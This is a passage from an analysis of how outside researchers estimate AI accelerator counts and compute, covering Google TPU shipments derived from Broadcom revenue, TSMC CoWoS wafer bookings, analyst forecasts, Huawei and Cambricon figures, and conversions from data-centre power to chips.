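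An error in estimated spending also changes the compute estimate more for TPUs than for Nvidia's older GPUs. At $12,000 per chip, a billion dollars buys about 190,000 H100e of Ironwoods, compared with 33,000 to 45,000 H100s at Nvidia's 2025 prices.

### Chip counts and compute totals

The comparison of the v6e and v7 suggests that compute totals are more reliable than chip counts. However, a revision to Epoch AI's model in January 2026 raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. After experts commented on the model, Epoch AI had assumed faster switches to new TPUs and slightly lower margins for Broadcom.

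The compute estimate changed so much because the revised model replaced some older TPUs with v6es. A v6e costs about 50% more than a v5e but is almost five times as fast, so the same spending buys fewer chips but far more compute. The lower margins made every TPU cheaper, which probably more than offset the drop in the number of chips.

The compute estimate is therefore more reliable than the chip count only when price and speed rise together from one model to the next, as they did from the v6e to the v7. When a new TPU offers much more compute per dollar than the old one, the chip count is more reliable. The compute estimate for 2024 depends heavily on the date of the switch from the v5e to the v6e, but the estimate for 2026 should depend less on whether a given payment bought v6es or v7s.

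The revision also shows how much the estimate depends on a few experts, whose comments on the production schedule and margins led to a 36% increase. The median estimate for Google's TPUs at the end of 2025 is now almost 4 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Without the increase, the median would be about 2.9 million, below the bottom of that interval. This comparison is rough because the revision did not affect every quarter equally, but the change was about as large as the interval allows for all errors combined.

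### The third quarter of 2026

Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. This is the most recent figure, and it comes from *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026). The computing power of those TPUs, 2 million H100e, equals about half of all the TPU compute that Google had accumulated by the end of 2025. The computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in three months, while quarterly sales of computing power across all AI chips have been doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

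The figures from Somala and You imply that the average TPU shipped rose from about 2.1 H100e in the second quarter to 2.5 in the third. An Ironwood counts as 2.3, so the second-quarter shipments must have included some weaker models. The third-quarter average doesn't show how many chips belonged to the next generation, because both totals are round numbers and the true average could easily equal Ironwood's.

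Broadcom's revenue provides a rough check. Its AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026, according to Financial Express' *UBS stays bullish on Broadcom’s AI story* (2026). Custom accelerators made up 73% of that, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* (2026), which comes to $12.2 billion. At $12,000 each, 800,000 TPUs would cost $9.6 billion, or 79% of the accelerator revenue. This is close to the 78% that HSBC had forecast as Google's share for 2026.

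The check assumes that the estimate refers to Broadcom's fiscal quarter rather than July through September. That seems likely, because the estimate appeared on 4 November, before Broadcom had reported any later results. The check isn't independent evidence if the estimate started from the same revenue, as Epoch AI's TPU model does, but it helps narrow down the price. At $15,000 each, the top of UBS's range, 800,000 TPUs would have accounted for $12 billion of revenue and left almost nothing for other accelerators, although Broadcom had started shipping a chip for OpenAI that quarter.

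The growth rates are harder to reconcile, because the number of TPUs rose faster than Broadcom's AI revenue even as the mix shifted towards more expensive models. Either TPUs must have made up a larger share of that revenue than in the previous quarter, or their prices must have fallen. A larger share is plausible given the volume of orders from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

The accelerator share is also changing. Someone still using 65–70% would estimate Broadcom's accelerator revenue for that quarter at $10.9–11.7 billion, which is 4–11% too low. The error is easy to fix as long as Broadcom keeps announcing the percentage.

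Some shipped TPUs may not be running yet. On the call about these results, Tan said Broadcom could "ship significantly more" but wondered whether customers would deploy the chips on time (Millward 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Part of the jump to 800,000 could therefore reach data centres in a later quarter.

### TPUs sold outside Google

Epoch AI designed its method for a time when Google bought nearly every TPU. *TPUv7* (Patel and Xie, 2025) attributed a large increase in TPU orders for 2026 to Google's decision to sell systems to other companies. In the quarter to August 2026, Broadcom shipped large numbers of Ironwoods to both Anthropic and Google, according to Toyo Keizai. Broadcom now has six accelerator customers and expects Anthropic to be the largest in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028* (2026).

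An estimate of the worldwide TPU total from Broadcom's revenue now has to include Anthropic's purchases as well as Google's, even though Google may not own the chips Anthropic buys. It still has to exclude revenue from accelerators that OpenAI and Meta buy to their own designs. Broadcom does not publish its revenue by customer, so each additional large customer makes Google's share harder to estimate.

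The price also becomes less certain, because some customers buy complete systems. Mint reported that Anthropic had placed two TPU orders worth $21 billion in total, which would buy 1.75 million Ironwoods at Epoch AI's $12,000 per chip. But the price of a complete system includes other equipment, which made up about 30% of the price of the H100 server that SemiAnalysis priced in 2023. If the share were the same for TPU systems, $21 billion would buy about 1.2 million Ironwoods.

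Reports of Anthropic's orders don't establish how many TPUs the $21 billion covers. SemiAnalysis reported that, of the million or more TPUs Anthropic wanted, it would buy at least 400,000 directly and rent at least 600,000 through Google's cloud. The $21 billion can hardly have paid for only 400,000 chips, since that would be more than $50,000 each, so the orders probably cover later purchases too. The rented TPUs don't complicate the estimate, because Google still buys them from Broadcom.

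The estimate also depends on which company sells the system. If Broadcom sells it to Anthropic, Broadcom's revenue includes the system's other parts, so dividing that revenue by the price of a bare chip gives too many TPUs. If Google buys the chips from Broadcom and sells the finished system, dividing Broadcom's revenue from the chips by the chip price still works, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, also records a sale of the same chips.

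According to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* (2026), Google rents TPUs to outside users through its cloud, sells systems for customers' own data centres, and sells TPUs through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak forecast $84 billion of TPU sales for 2027, excluding cloud rental, at a gross margin of 30%.

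Alphabet's sales could eventually provide a second way to estimate TPU numbers. At a 30% margin, systems sold for $84 billion would cost Google about $59 billion, and some of that would pay for parts other than TPUs. Dividing the full $84 billion by $12,000 per chip would therefore give too high a count, 7 million TPUs. Adding an estimate from Alphabet's sales to one based on Broadcom's revenue would also count many of the same chips twice.

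Epoch AI's own cost figures could lead to a similar mistake. Epoch AI plans to adjust its listed TPU costs to the average price across all customers, now that Google is no longer the only customer. That price is right for adding up what buyers spend on AI chips, but dividing Broadcom's revenue by it would underestimate the number of TPUs, because the price would include Google's profit on outside sales.

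### New models and another design partner

Google announced two eighth-generation chips in April 2026, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. The Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek joined Broadcom as a design partner for this generation. Broadcom had been the exclusive partner since 2015, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy*. Any TPUs that Google buys through MediaTek will be missing from Broadcom's revenue, so a count based on Broadcom alone will be too low. Somala and You's estimate of 800,000 covers only Broadcom's shipments.

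Reports disagree about which company is responsible for the 8i. In April, The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* assigned the 8i and some cheaper variants to MediaTek, and the 8t to Broadcom. Toyo Keizai later reported that Broadcom had begun shipping the 8i to Google in volume, and Asianet Newsable described it as a Broadcom design. These two reports are probably more reliable, since they came several months later and covered Broadcom's own results. If they are right, Broadcom's revenue still includes a larger part of TPU production than The Next Web's article implied. The Next Web also reported that Google was in talks with Marvell, an American chip company, about another inference TPU.

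The new chips also need new price estimates. The 8i has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, 50% more than Ironwood's 192. At $15 per gigabyte, the extra memory would add about $1,400 to the production cost and, at a 60% margin, $3,600 to the price. An 8i would then sell for more than $15,000 even if its other components cost the same as Ironwood's. Using Ironwood's price of $12,000 would overestimate the number of 8i chips by about 30%.

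Most of that extra money would not buy faster arithmetic. Google rates the 8i at 10.1 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. If it runs at half that speed with 8-bit numbers, it is only about 10% faster than Ironwood and counts as roughly 2.5 H100e. Each dollar spent on the 8i would then buy about 15% fewer H100e than a dollar spent on Ironwood. As Broadcom moves from Ironwood to the 8i, its TPU revenue will probably grow faster than the H100e it ships.

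## Analysts' shipment estimates and the supply chain behind them

Supply-chain analysts estimate chip output before or during production at TSMC. Every leading accelerator designed outside China requires TSMC production capacity and high-bandwidth memory from one of a few suppliers. Analysts at banks and research firms estimate the total supply of each input, how much each chip designer has booked and how many chips those bookings would make. They can do this without knowing chip prices. Unlike estimates based on Broadcom's revenue, theirs can include the TPUs that Google buys through MediaTek.

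Analysts watch CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), TSMC's main advanced packaging process, more closely than any other input. TSMC places the processor and its memory side by side on an interposer, a layer of very fine wiring that carries data between them. It makes many interposers on each 12-inch wafer, so analysts measure packaging capacity in wafers per month. TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from about 10,000 wafers a month in 2022 to nearly 70,000 in 2025, according to 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？*, a Chinese article on the competition for that capacity.

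### From wafers to chips

The basic calculation is short:

number of chips = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × share of packages that work

In June 2026 an American bank used wafer bookings to estimate output of the TPU 8t, Google's new training chip. MediaTek had booked 180,000 wafers for 2027, enough for about 3.6 million chips, according to 聯合新聞網's *外資：台積電及聯發科訂單報佳音 CPU 開始大量消耗2.5D先進封裝產能*. That implies about 20 working packages per wafer.

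A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so fitting 20 packages on it allows at most 3,500 for each, including waste at the round edge. The largest CoWoS packages that TSMC made in 2026 cover about 4,700 square millimetres. At most 15 of those fit on a wafer, so 180,000 wafers would make no more than 2.7 million 8t chips if the 8t's package were that large. TSMC's packaging yield on its largest product is above 98%, so defects at this stage affect the estimate less than an error of one package per wafer.

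The number of wafers each designer will get is harder to find out. The bank raised its forecast for 8t chips by 44%, from 2.5 million, after finding that MediaTek had secured enough substrates, the bases on which the packages sit. MediaTek did this partly by helping Google obtain a scarce glass cloth used in the substrates.

Morgan Stanley estimated demand for CoWoS wafers by customer, based on a survey of suppliers:

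| Customer | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Broadcom | 300,000 | 484,000 |
| AMD | 130,000 | 530,000 |
| Amazon's chip programmes | 88,000 | 126,000 |
| MediaTek | 40,000 | 180,000 |
| All customers in the survey | 1,384,000 | 2,682,000 |

Many of these wafers do not become accelerators. Broadcom's share includes network switch chips and custom chips for companies other than Google, and Nvidia needs more than 100,000 wafers for its Vera server processors. Jacobs, in *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028*, reported an estimate by the Taiwanese firm Fubon that Nvidia supplied 8.2 million data-centre GPUs in 2026, or about 10 for each of its wafers. At that rate, counting the Vera wafers as GPU wafers would overstate Nvidia's GPU output by about a million. This mistake is becoming easier to make as demand for server processors grows. Yang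 (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects this demand to raise AMD's share of CoWoS in 2027 and lower Nvidia's.

Analysts also disagree about the bookings themselves. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, put the combined 2027 demand of Broadcom and MediaTek at 393,000 wafers, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. Morgan Stanley's figures add up to 664,000. At 20 chips per wafer, 393,000 wafers would make 7.9 million chips, almost exactly DIGITIMES's TPU forecast for that year. That would leave no wafers for Broadcom's other products, so DIGITIMES may have excluded them.

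### Memory, silicon and the limits on output

Google's memory orders provide a separate check on shipment estimates, but analysts need to know which TPUs the memory is for. Each TPU 8i has 50% more memory than an Ironwood, so the memory in a million Ironwoods would supply only 667,000 8i chips.

Analysts also track the wafers on which TSMC makes the processors. Most new accelerators use its 3-nanometre process, N3. SemiAnalysis calculated that moving a quarter of smartphone production on N3 to AI would let TSMC make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more Ironwood TPUs, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. SemiAnalysis put AI's share of N3 output at just under 60% in 2026, while UBS put cloud AI products' share of N3 demand at 35% for the same year. The two firms may define AI chips differently, but the gap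 is large for a figure that both need to estimate chip output.

The scarcest input limits how many chips can be made. In December 2025, Google was rumoured to be getting 4 million TPUs in 2026. According to 葉, in *Google挑戰400萬片TPU有難度 關鍵卡在台積電*, Fubon's analysts expected only 3.1–3.2 million because one TSMC packaging plant was full, Apple had reserved part of a second, and the next part of that second plant would not open until late 2026.

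For the same reason, demand for wafers is not a forecast of shipments. UBS expects the industry's CoWoS capacity to grow from 160,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 250,000 a year later. If capacity grows evenly, the industry can process about 2.46 million wafers in 2027. Morgan Stanley's estimate of demand is 9% higher.

Forecasts of capacity have also changed quickly. In December 2025 analysts expected TSMC to reach 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. By July 2026 the reported figure was at least 200,000 during 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). TSMC usually settles each customer's share around June of the year before, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI 加速器需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預期*, so forecasts made in winter are partly guesses about TSMC's decision. Shares can still change after June. In September 2026 TSMC was still adjusting its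 allocations, and Amazon's chip unit had gained 3-nanometre capacity (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

### The TPU forecasts side by side

The published forecasts for TPUs, in millions of chips, are easiest to compare in the order in which they appeared:

| Date | Forecaster | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Fubon | 3.1–3.2 | | |
| December 2025 | Morgan Stanley | | 5 | |
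| January 2026 | Morgan Stanley | | 6 | |
| February 2026 | UBS, Broadcom's TPUs only | 3.7 | over 5 | |
| July 2026 | Fubon, TPU v9 only | | | 12–15 |
| August 2026 | GF Securities | 4.5 | 8.8 | |
| October 2026 | DIGITIMES | 3.4 | 8.0 | |
| November 2026 | Ming-Chi Kuo | | 8–9 | 14–15 |

Mint reported the UBS forecast. *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026) reported the forecast from GF Securities, a Chinese broker. The DIGITIMES figure for 2026 follows from the 134% growth forecast in *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (DIGITIMES, 2026). Asianet Newsable reported the figures from Kuo, a Taiwan-based analyst known for his work on Apple's suppliers.

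UBS's and Kuo's forecasts for 2027 differ mostly because they counted different things. Kuo expects MediaTek to supply 45–50% of TPUs that year, according to 聯合新聞網's *Google壯大搶輝達地盤 TPU出貨看到2029年 聯發科、博通受惠*. That leaves 4–5 million for Broadcom, slightly fewer than UBS had forecast nine months earlier.

New orders explain more of the increase for later years. Kuo estimates that over 2028 and 2029 combined, OpenAI will want about 12 million TPUs and Anthropic about 14 million. He forecasts total shipments of 30–33 million over those two years, so the two companies would take roughly 80–87% of them.

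Fubon and Kuo seem to agree about 2028 shipments, but they expect different chips. Fubon's 12–15 million are all ninth-generation TPUs (v9). Kuo expects the eighth generation to make up most shipments until 2029, because the v9 needs an Intel packaging process whose capacity will be limited at first. The OpenAI and Anthropic orders are for eighth-generation chips and would leave only 4–7 million TPUs over two years for everything else, including the v9. The forecasts cannot both be right about the v9, and the difference matters for compute because the v9 is a larger design with four processor dies.

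When output is growing, counting chips when they are packaged rather than when they are delivered gives a higher figure for the same year. This may explain why some 2026 forecasts look high next to Somala and You's estimates, which imply that Broadcom shipped about 485,000 TPUs in the second quarter and 800,000 in the third. If the first quarter matched the second, Broadcom would have to ship 1.9 million in the fourth to reach UBS's forecast of 3.7 million, which is unlikely. The DIGITIMES total is easier to reconcile with these estimates because it is lower and includes TPUs made through MediaTek.

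Analysts' annual estimates can also count hundreds of thousands of chips in different years, depending on whether they use the calendar year or Broadcom's fiscal year, which ends two months earlier. At 800,000 TPUs a quarter, Broadcom ships more than 500,000 in those two months. News reports of forecasts often do not specify which year the analyst meant.

What counts as one chip will also become less clear for TPUs, as it did for Blackwell GPUs. The TPU 8i Max, due in 2027, has two TPU chips in one package, according to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips*.

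### Equal numbers of chips, unequal compute

Fubon's forecast drew attention because it compared 12–15 million Google TPUs with 12.4 million Nvidia GPUs for 2028. Google has not published the TPU v9's specifications, so nobody outside the supply chain can tell how the two totals would compare in computing power.

The wafer figures suggest that a typical Nvidia chip is much larger than a TPU. DIGITIMES forecasts 9.1 million Nvidia accelerators for 2027, and Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to use 1.2 million CoWoS wafers. Even excluding the wafers for Vera processors, that is about 8 GPUs per wafer, compared with 20 for the TPU 8t. SemiAnalysis's N3 calculation gives a similar ratio, with one Rubin using about as much silicon as two Ironwoods. Size is only a rough guide to speed, but the difference is a reason not to treat equal shipments as equal compute.

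Unit counts can also understate growth in a single company's computing power. GF Securities estimates that TPU shipments rose only 3% between 2024 and 2025, from 2.76 million to 2.85 million. But Epoch AI estimates that the TPUs Google received in 2025 had more than three times the computing power of those it received in 2023 and 2024 combined.

### Forecasts in dollars

Several banks and research firms forecast TPU revenue instead of the number of chips. Bloomberg Intelligence expects Google's TPU sales to rise from $12 billion in 2026 to more than $135 billion by 2028, including related hardware and software but excluding cloud rental. Evercore expects $113 billion from outside customers in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Evercore Sees Google TPU Sales Reaching $113 Billion in 2028* (2026). Morgan Stanley expects $108 billion that year, according to 金融界's *AI推理时代，TPU需求炸裂式扩张* (2026).

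Morgan Stanley revised its assumptions after a potential commitment of about $35 billion for a million TPUs. That is about $35,000 per TPU, which covers a complete system and Google's profit. At that price, the three forecasts for 2028 amount to between 3.1 and 3.9 million TPUs.

These revenue forecasts are hard to reconcile with Kuo's order figures. He expects OpenAI to buy its 12 million TPUs outright. If a third of them arrived in 2028, they would cost $140 billion at $35,000 each, more than Bloomberg Intelligence's minimum forecast for all customers. Anthropic has an option to buy up to $150 billion of TPUs between 2028 and 2031, which would cover 4.3 million at that price. Kuo expects it to need 14 million in two years, so it would have to rent most of them or pay far less per chip. Kuo may be counting the chips customers have asked for, while the revenue forecasts may be based on what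 Google can deliver.

### Early TPU counts

TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, produced one of the first widely used TPU counts, about 2 million for 2023. It estimated production from the revenue of Broadcom and memory suppliers. For its 2024 estimate of the compute held by large technology companies, Epoch AI matched TechInsights' volumes with TPU release dates to work out how many of each model Google had.

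Epoch AI combined this with a report from SemiAnalysis that Google had "millions" of TPUs in data centres drawing over a gigawatt of power. If the whole fleet was as energy-efficient as the TPU v4, that power would support the equivalent of about 650,000 H100s. This is probably an underestimate, since newer TPUs do more work per watt.

Epoch AI's later model estimates TPU shipments at about 500,000 in the first quarter of 2024, an annual rate of about 2 million. This only modestly supports TechInsights' figure, because both estimates rely on Broadcom's revenue.

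### Huawei and Cambricon

The widest disagreement is over Huawei. Epoch AI collected these estimates of its Ascend accelerators for 2025:

| Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | | | 200,000 |
| Bloomberg | | about 300,000 | |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |

The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. That would make its count much lower, because Huawei had also used processor dies from TSMC and imported memory. In that case, the 200,000 figure is closer to what China could make alone, while the 805,000 figure is closer to how many accelerators Huawei produced.

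SemiAnalysis estimates only 15% more chips than Bernstein, but many more of them are 910Cs, which are more than twice as fast as 910Bs. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, SemiAnalysis's chips come to about 550,000 H100e, roughly 40% more than Bernstein's total of about 390,000.

Epoch AI mostly followed SemiAnalysis because SemiAnalysis's work was more detailed and the firm knows the industry well. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's figures fall outside that range, so a wider interval would be easier to defend.

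Analysts' shipment estimates can rarely be compared with company figures, but Cambricon's can. Epoch AI used the production growth rate in the company's 2025 annual report to calculate that it made about 25,042 chips in 2024. Analysts had estimated shipments of 25,000–26,000 of its main accelerator, the Siyuan 590. The agreement is weaker than it appears, because the production figure covers all products and Cambricon also sold an estimated 13,900 small chips for devices outside data centres that year. Unless those came from older stock, it made fewer than 25,042 accelerators.

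Epoch AI estimated that Cambricon sold about 110,000 Siyuan 590s in 2025 by subtracting about 7,200 of the small chips from the company's total sales. Each 590 counts as 0.26 H100e, so together they equal about 29,000 H100s. Even a large error in this estimate would hardly change a world total.

### How independent the forecasts are

Analysts rarely publish the models they use to produce their estimates, so outsiders cannot check how many packages per wafer they assume or how they treat switch chips. For this reason, Epoch AI gives no uncertainty intervals for the Cambricon figures it takes from analysts. Analysts also question many of the same suppliers in Taiwan, so when several forecasts are similar, outsiders cannot tell how many separate observations they are based on.

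The 3.6 million estimate for the TPU 8t and the 180,000 wafers that a later Morgan Stanley wafer survey gives MediaTek probably came from one team, though a reader might take one as confirmation of the other. The June report doesn't name the bank behind the 3.6 million figure, but the bank's earlier estimate of 2.5 million matches one that Morgan Stanley published in January, according to 聯合新聞網's *大摩估TPU將貢獻這家公司百億美元 大升目標價至2,088元*.

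GF Securities and DIGITIMES differ by about 10% in their forecasts for 2027 but by more than 30% for 2026, although most of 2026 had passed when DIGITIMES published its report. If both had good independent evidence of shipments, their estimates should be closer for 2026 than for 2027. They may agree on 2027 because both relied on the same reports of capacity booked for that year.

Analysts also write for investors. Morgan Stanley published its January forecast of 6 million TPUs in a report that also raised the bank's target price for MediaTek's shares by 31%. Banks have a reason to be accurate, because being wrong often loses them credibility with clients, and Morgan Stanley had checked its numbers with memory and substrate suppliers. But those suppliers benefit when investors expect strong demand, and a customer worried about shortages may book more capacity than it will use.

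The forecasts also change too much to treat any one as a measurement. In December 2025 a DIGITIMES analyst forecast 11.8 million GPUs and just over 10 million custom chips for 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *谷歌TPU開啟ASIC應用洪潮 估2017年突破千萬顆與輝達GPU近伯仲之間*. Ten months later the firm forecast 10.7 million GPUs and 15.3 million custom chips.

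## Evidence from data centres and power, and the Trainium2 error

Outsiders can also estimate the number of chips after delivery by studying the data centres that house them. Large groups of accelerators need power and cooling equipment, much of which is visible in satellite images or described in public permits. Epoch AI uses this evidence to estimate a site's power capacity, then divides it by the power each installed chip needs. This method doesn't require chip prices or forecasts of factory output, but it depends on knowing which chips are inside and misses any site that nobody has found.

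### From buildings to power

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and databases, then looks for them in satellite images. An AI data centre differs from a warehouse in having cooling units on the roof or beside the building, rows of diesel backup generators, and an electrical substation. Images taken over several months show when workers finish the roof and install the equipment, which indicates roughly when the building can start operating.

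Cooling equipment is a good guide to power because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch AI's researchers took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on the type of unit, its size and its fans. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to servers, networking and storage. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

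A unit's true cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, because operators can run the same equipment in different ways. The errors found so far are smaller: the model was almost exactly right in two cases where Epoch AI learned the true capacity, and in others its result was 77–118% of a reference value. But the researchers had used those reference values to adjust the model, so this is a weak test. They expect 80% of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

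Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

Air-quality permits provide a separate check, because American operators normally need one for diesel generators and it lists the number and size of the generators they plan to install. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, though at the largest AI sites it is increasingly often much lower. Company statements sometimes give the power or the number of chips directly. For the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts (MW) per building, and settled on 147 MW.

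Different researchers can reach different results from similar evidence. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* covers an Amazon campus in Indiana that Epoch AI had expected to be the first to reach a gigawatt. SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to *Data Centers 2026* from the newsletter datacenterrichness. Outsiders can't easily find out why the two differ, because SemiAnalysis sells its model privately. Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to interpret the satellite images, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out.

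### Converting a gigawatt into chips

If a company discloses how many chips a site has, Epoch AI can use that number. Otherwise it calculates:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

A chip's rated power is roughly the most it draws continuously. The server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking parts in the same server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, accounts for the other computing equipment on the site. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI calculates the server overhead from data sheets. For TPUs and other custom chips, it uses a combined factor of 1.74 for both overheads, taken from an Nvidia rack.

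Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 125,600 Ironwoods on 210 MW of IT power at Lake Mariner, a site with TPUs for Anthropic. That is about 1,670 watts per chip, and dividing by 1.74 gives a rated power of about 960 watts. It also lists an expansion at Abilene that added 100,800 B300 GPUs and 206 MW, or about 2,040 watts per GPU. Epoch AI probably calculated at least the Lake Mariner count from power, so these figures illustrate the conversion but do not test it.

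For one gigawatt of IT power, the calculation is:

1,000,000,000 watts ÷ (960 × 1.74) = about 600,000 Ironwoods, or 1.4 million H100e

1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 2,040 = about 490,000 B300s, or 1.24 million H100e

The result is lower if the gigawatt also powers the cooling and the rest of the building. Epoch AI assumes that a whole facility needs 1.2 times its IT power if a hyperscaler runs it and 1.4 times otherwise.

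| What the gigawatt covers | Ironwood TPUs | B300 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| IT power only | 600,000 (1.40 million H100e) | 490,000 (1.24 million H100e) |
| Whole facility, at 1.2 times IT power | 500,000 (1.16 million H100e) | 410,000 (1.03 million H100e) |
| Whole facility, at 1.4 times IT power | 430,000 (1.00 million H100e) | 350,000 (0.88 million H100e) |

Someone who mistakes a facility's total power for its IT power will therefore overestimate how many chips it has by 20–40%. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's *Data Centers* have 20.4 GW of total capacity, 1.3 times their 15.7 GW of IT power. Estimates based on electricity bills would be too low, because these sites' average power use is typically only 60–80% of capacity.

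In the example, a gigawatt of Ironwoods provides 13% more compute than a gigawatt of B300s, but this depends on applying an Nvidia server overhead to Google's servers. If the combined factor for TPUs were 2.0 instead of 1.74, a gigawatt of IT power would support 520,000 Ironwoods, or 1.21 million H100e, slightly less than the B300s provide. With a factor of 1.5, it would support 1.62 million H100e.

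Assuming the wrong chip can affect a compute estimate more than any of these overheads. In November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, although its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW. The researchers had assumed that the site contained only Huawei's Ascend 910C. They now think it has a mix of three Ascend models and Nvidia's H20.

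### How much the datasets cover

Earlier researchers relied mainly on what the owners of large computers announced. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled a list of 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025 through automated web searches, existing lists and manual research. They counted a system if it used AI chips on a single campus and, when it started operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system. They looked up each system's number and type of chips, owner, location and starting date.

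The computing performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, while their power needs doubled about every year. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 Nvidia chips and needed about 300 MW of power.

Pilz and colleagues compared their dataset with estimates of chip production and sales and concluded that it covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. It covered about 15% of the chips held by the largest companies and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. Systems used to train famous models are more likely to attract publicity than those used to answer users' questions.

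Google's machines are under-represented because the company kept TPUs in its own data centres and rarely announced new installations. Nvidia's customers had more reason to publicise theirs. Pilz and colleagues believe that the overall distribution in their dataset is still broadly representative. That may hold for their comparison of countries, but the dataset is a poor basis for comparing TPUs with GPUs, because Google's secrecy would make it appear to have fewer chips than it did.

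Satellite images reduce reliance on announcements, and coverage has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 large American sites. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites with 44% of global AI compute. The estimated share for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30–79%.

This percentage depends partly on the sales estimates, because Epoch AI uses its sales database to estimate the world total. If that database overcounts chips, the percentage will be too low. The data centre dataset also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and many under 100 MW, which together could hold a lot of compute.

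### Google's campuses

Google's power capacity is easier to estimate than its number of TPUs. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* and *Google Council Bluffs (East)* cover campuses in Nebraska and Iowa that each have 237 MW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that Papillion has 101,000 H100e and Council Bluffs has 339,000. The estimates differ because Epoch AI assumes that Papillion has TPU v4s and v5s, while Council Bluffs also has v6es and Ironwoods.

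The researchers choose these models by looking at which TPUs Google was receiving shortly before each building opened. This assumption matters more as chips improve. In Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the first building, which opened in 2024, provides 40,000 H100e, while a fifth building with the same power, expected in 2028, would provide about 400,000.

The assumption can also change after a building has opened. An earlier version of Epoch AI's *Google New Albany*, about a campus in Ohio, gave 207,000 H100e on 339 MW. The current estimate is 324,000 H100e on 333 MW, over 50% more compute on slightly less power.

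TPUs are also hard to count because Google runs search, advertising and ordinary cloud services as well as AI. The servers for those services use power and give off heat too, and cooling towers look the same whichever servers they cool. If an estimator attributed all of a campus's IT power to TPUs when ordinary servers used a quarter of it, the TPU count would be a third too high. Google can also replace old TPUs with new ones without changing anything visible from above.

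Estimating a data centre's IT power takes a lot of judgement even when the cooling evidence is good. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one building in Omaha and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Yet it puts the IT power of each Omaha building at only 79 MW. Spare cooling capacity may explain part of the gap, but the match with the permit confirms only how much heat the towers can remove.

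The images also can't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha campus but labels this "speculative".

### The Trainium2 estimate

Amazon's Trainium2 is a rare case where an outside estimate of the number of custom chips can be compared with the owner's count. Outsiders can't estimate that number by dividing sales revenue by price, because Amazon rents the chips out. Amazon does report annualised revenue of over $10 billion from its own chips, but that figure also includes Graviton, a general-purpose processor. Epoch AI therefore started its estimate from data centres.

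Most of the visible Trainium2 chips belonged to Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 the New Carlisle campus had about 714,000 and a second site, in Madison County, Mississippi, had about 320,000. To estimate the total from these 1.03 million chips, You and colleagues had to guess what share of all Trainium2s the two sites held, which they put at "perhaps about 50%".

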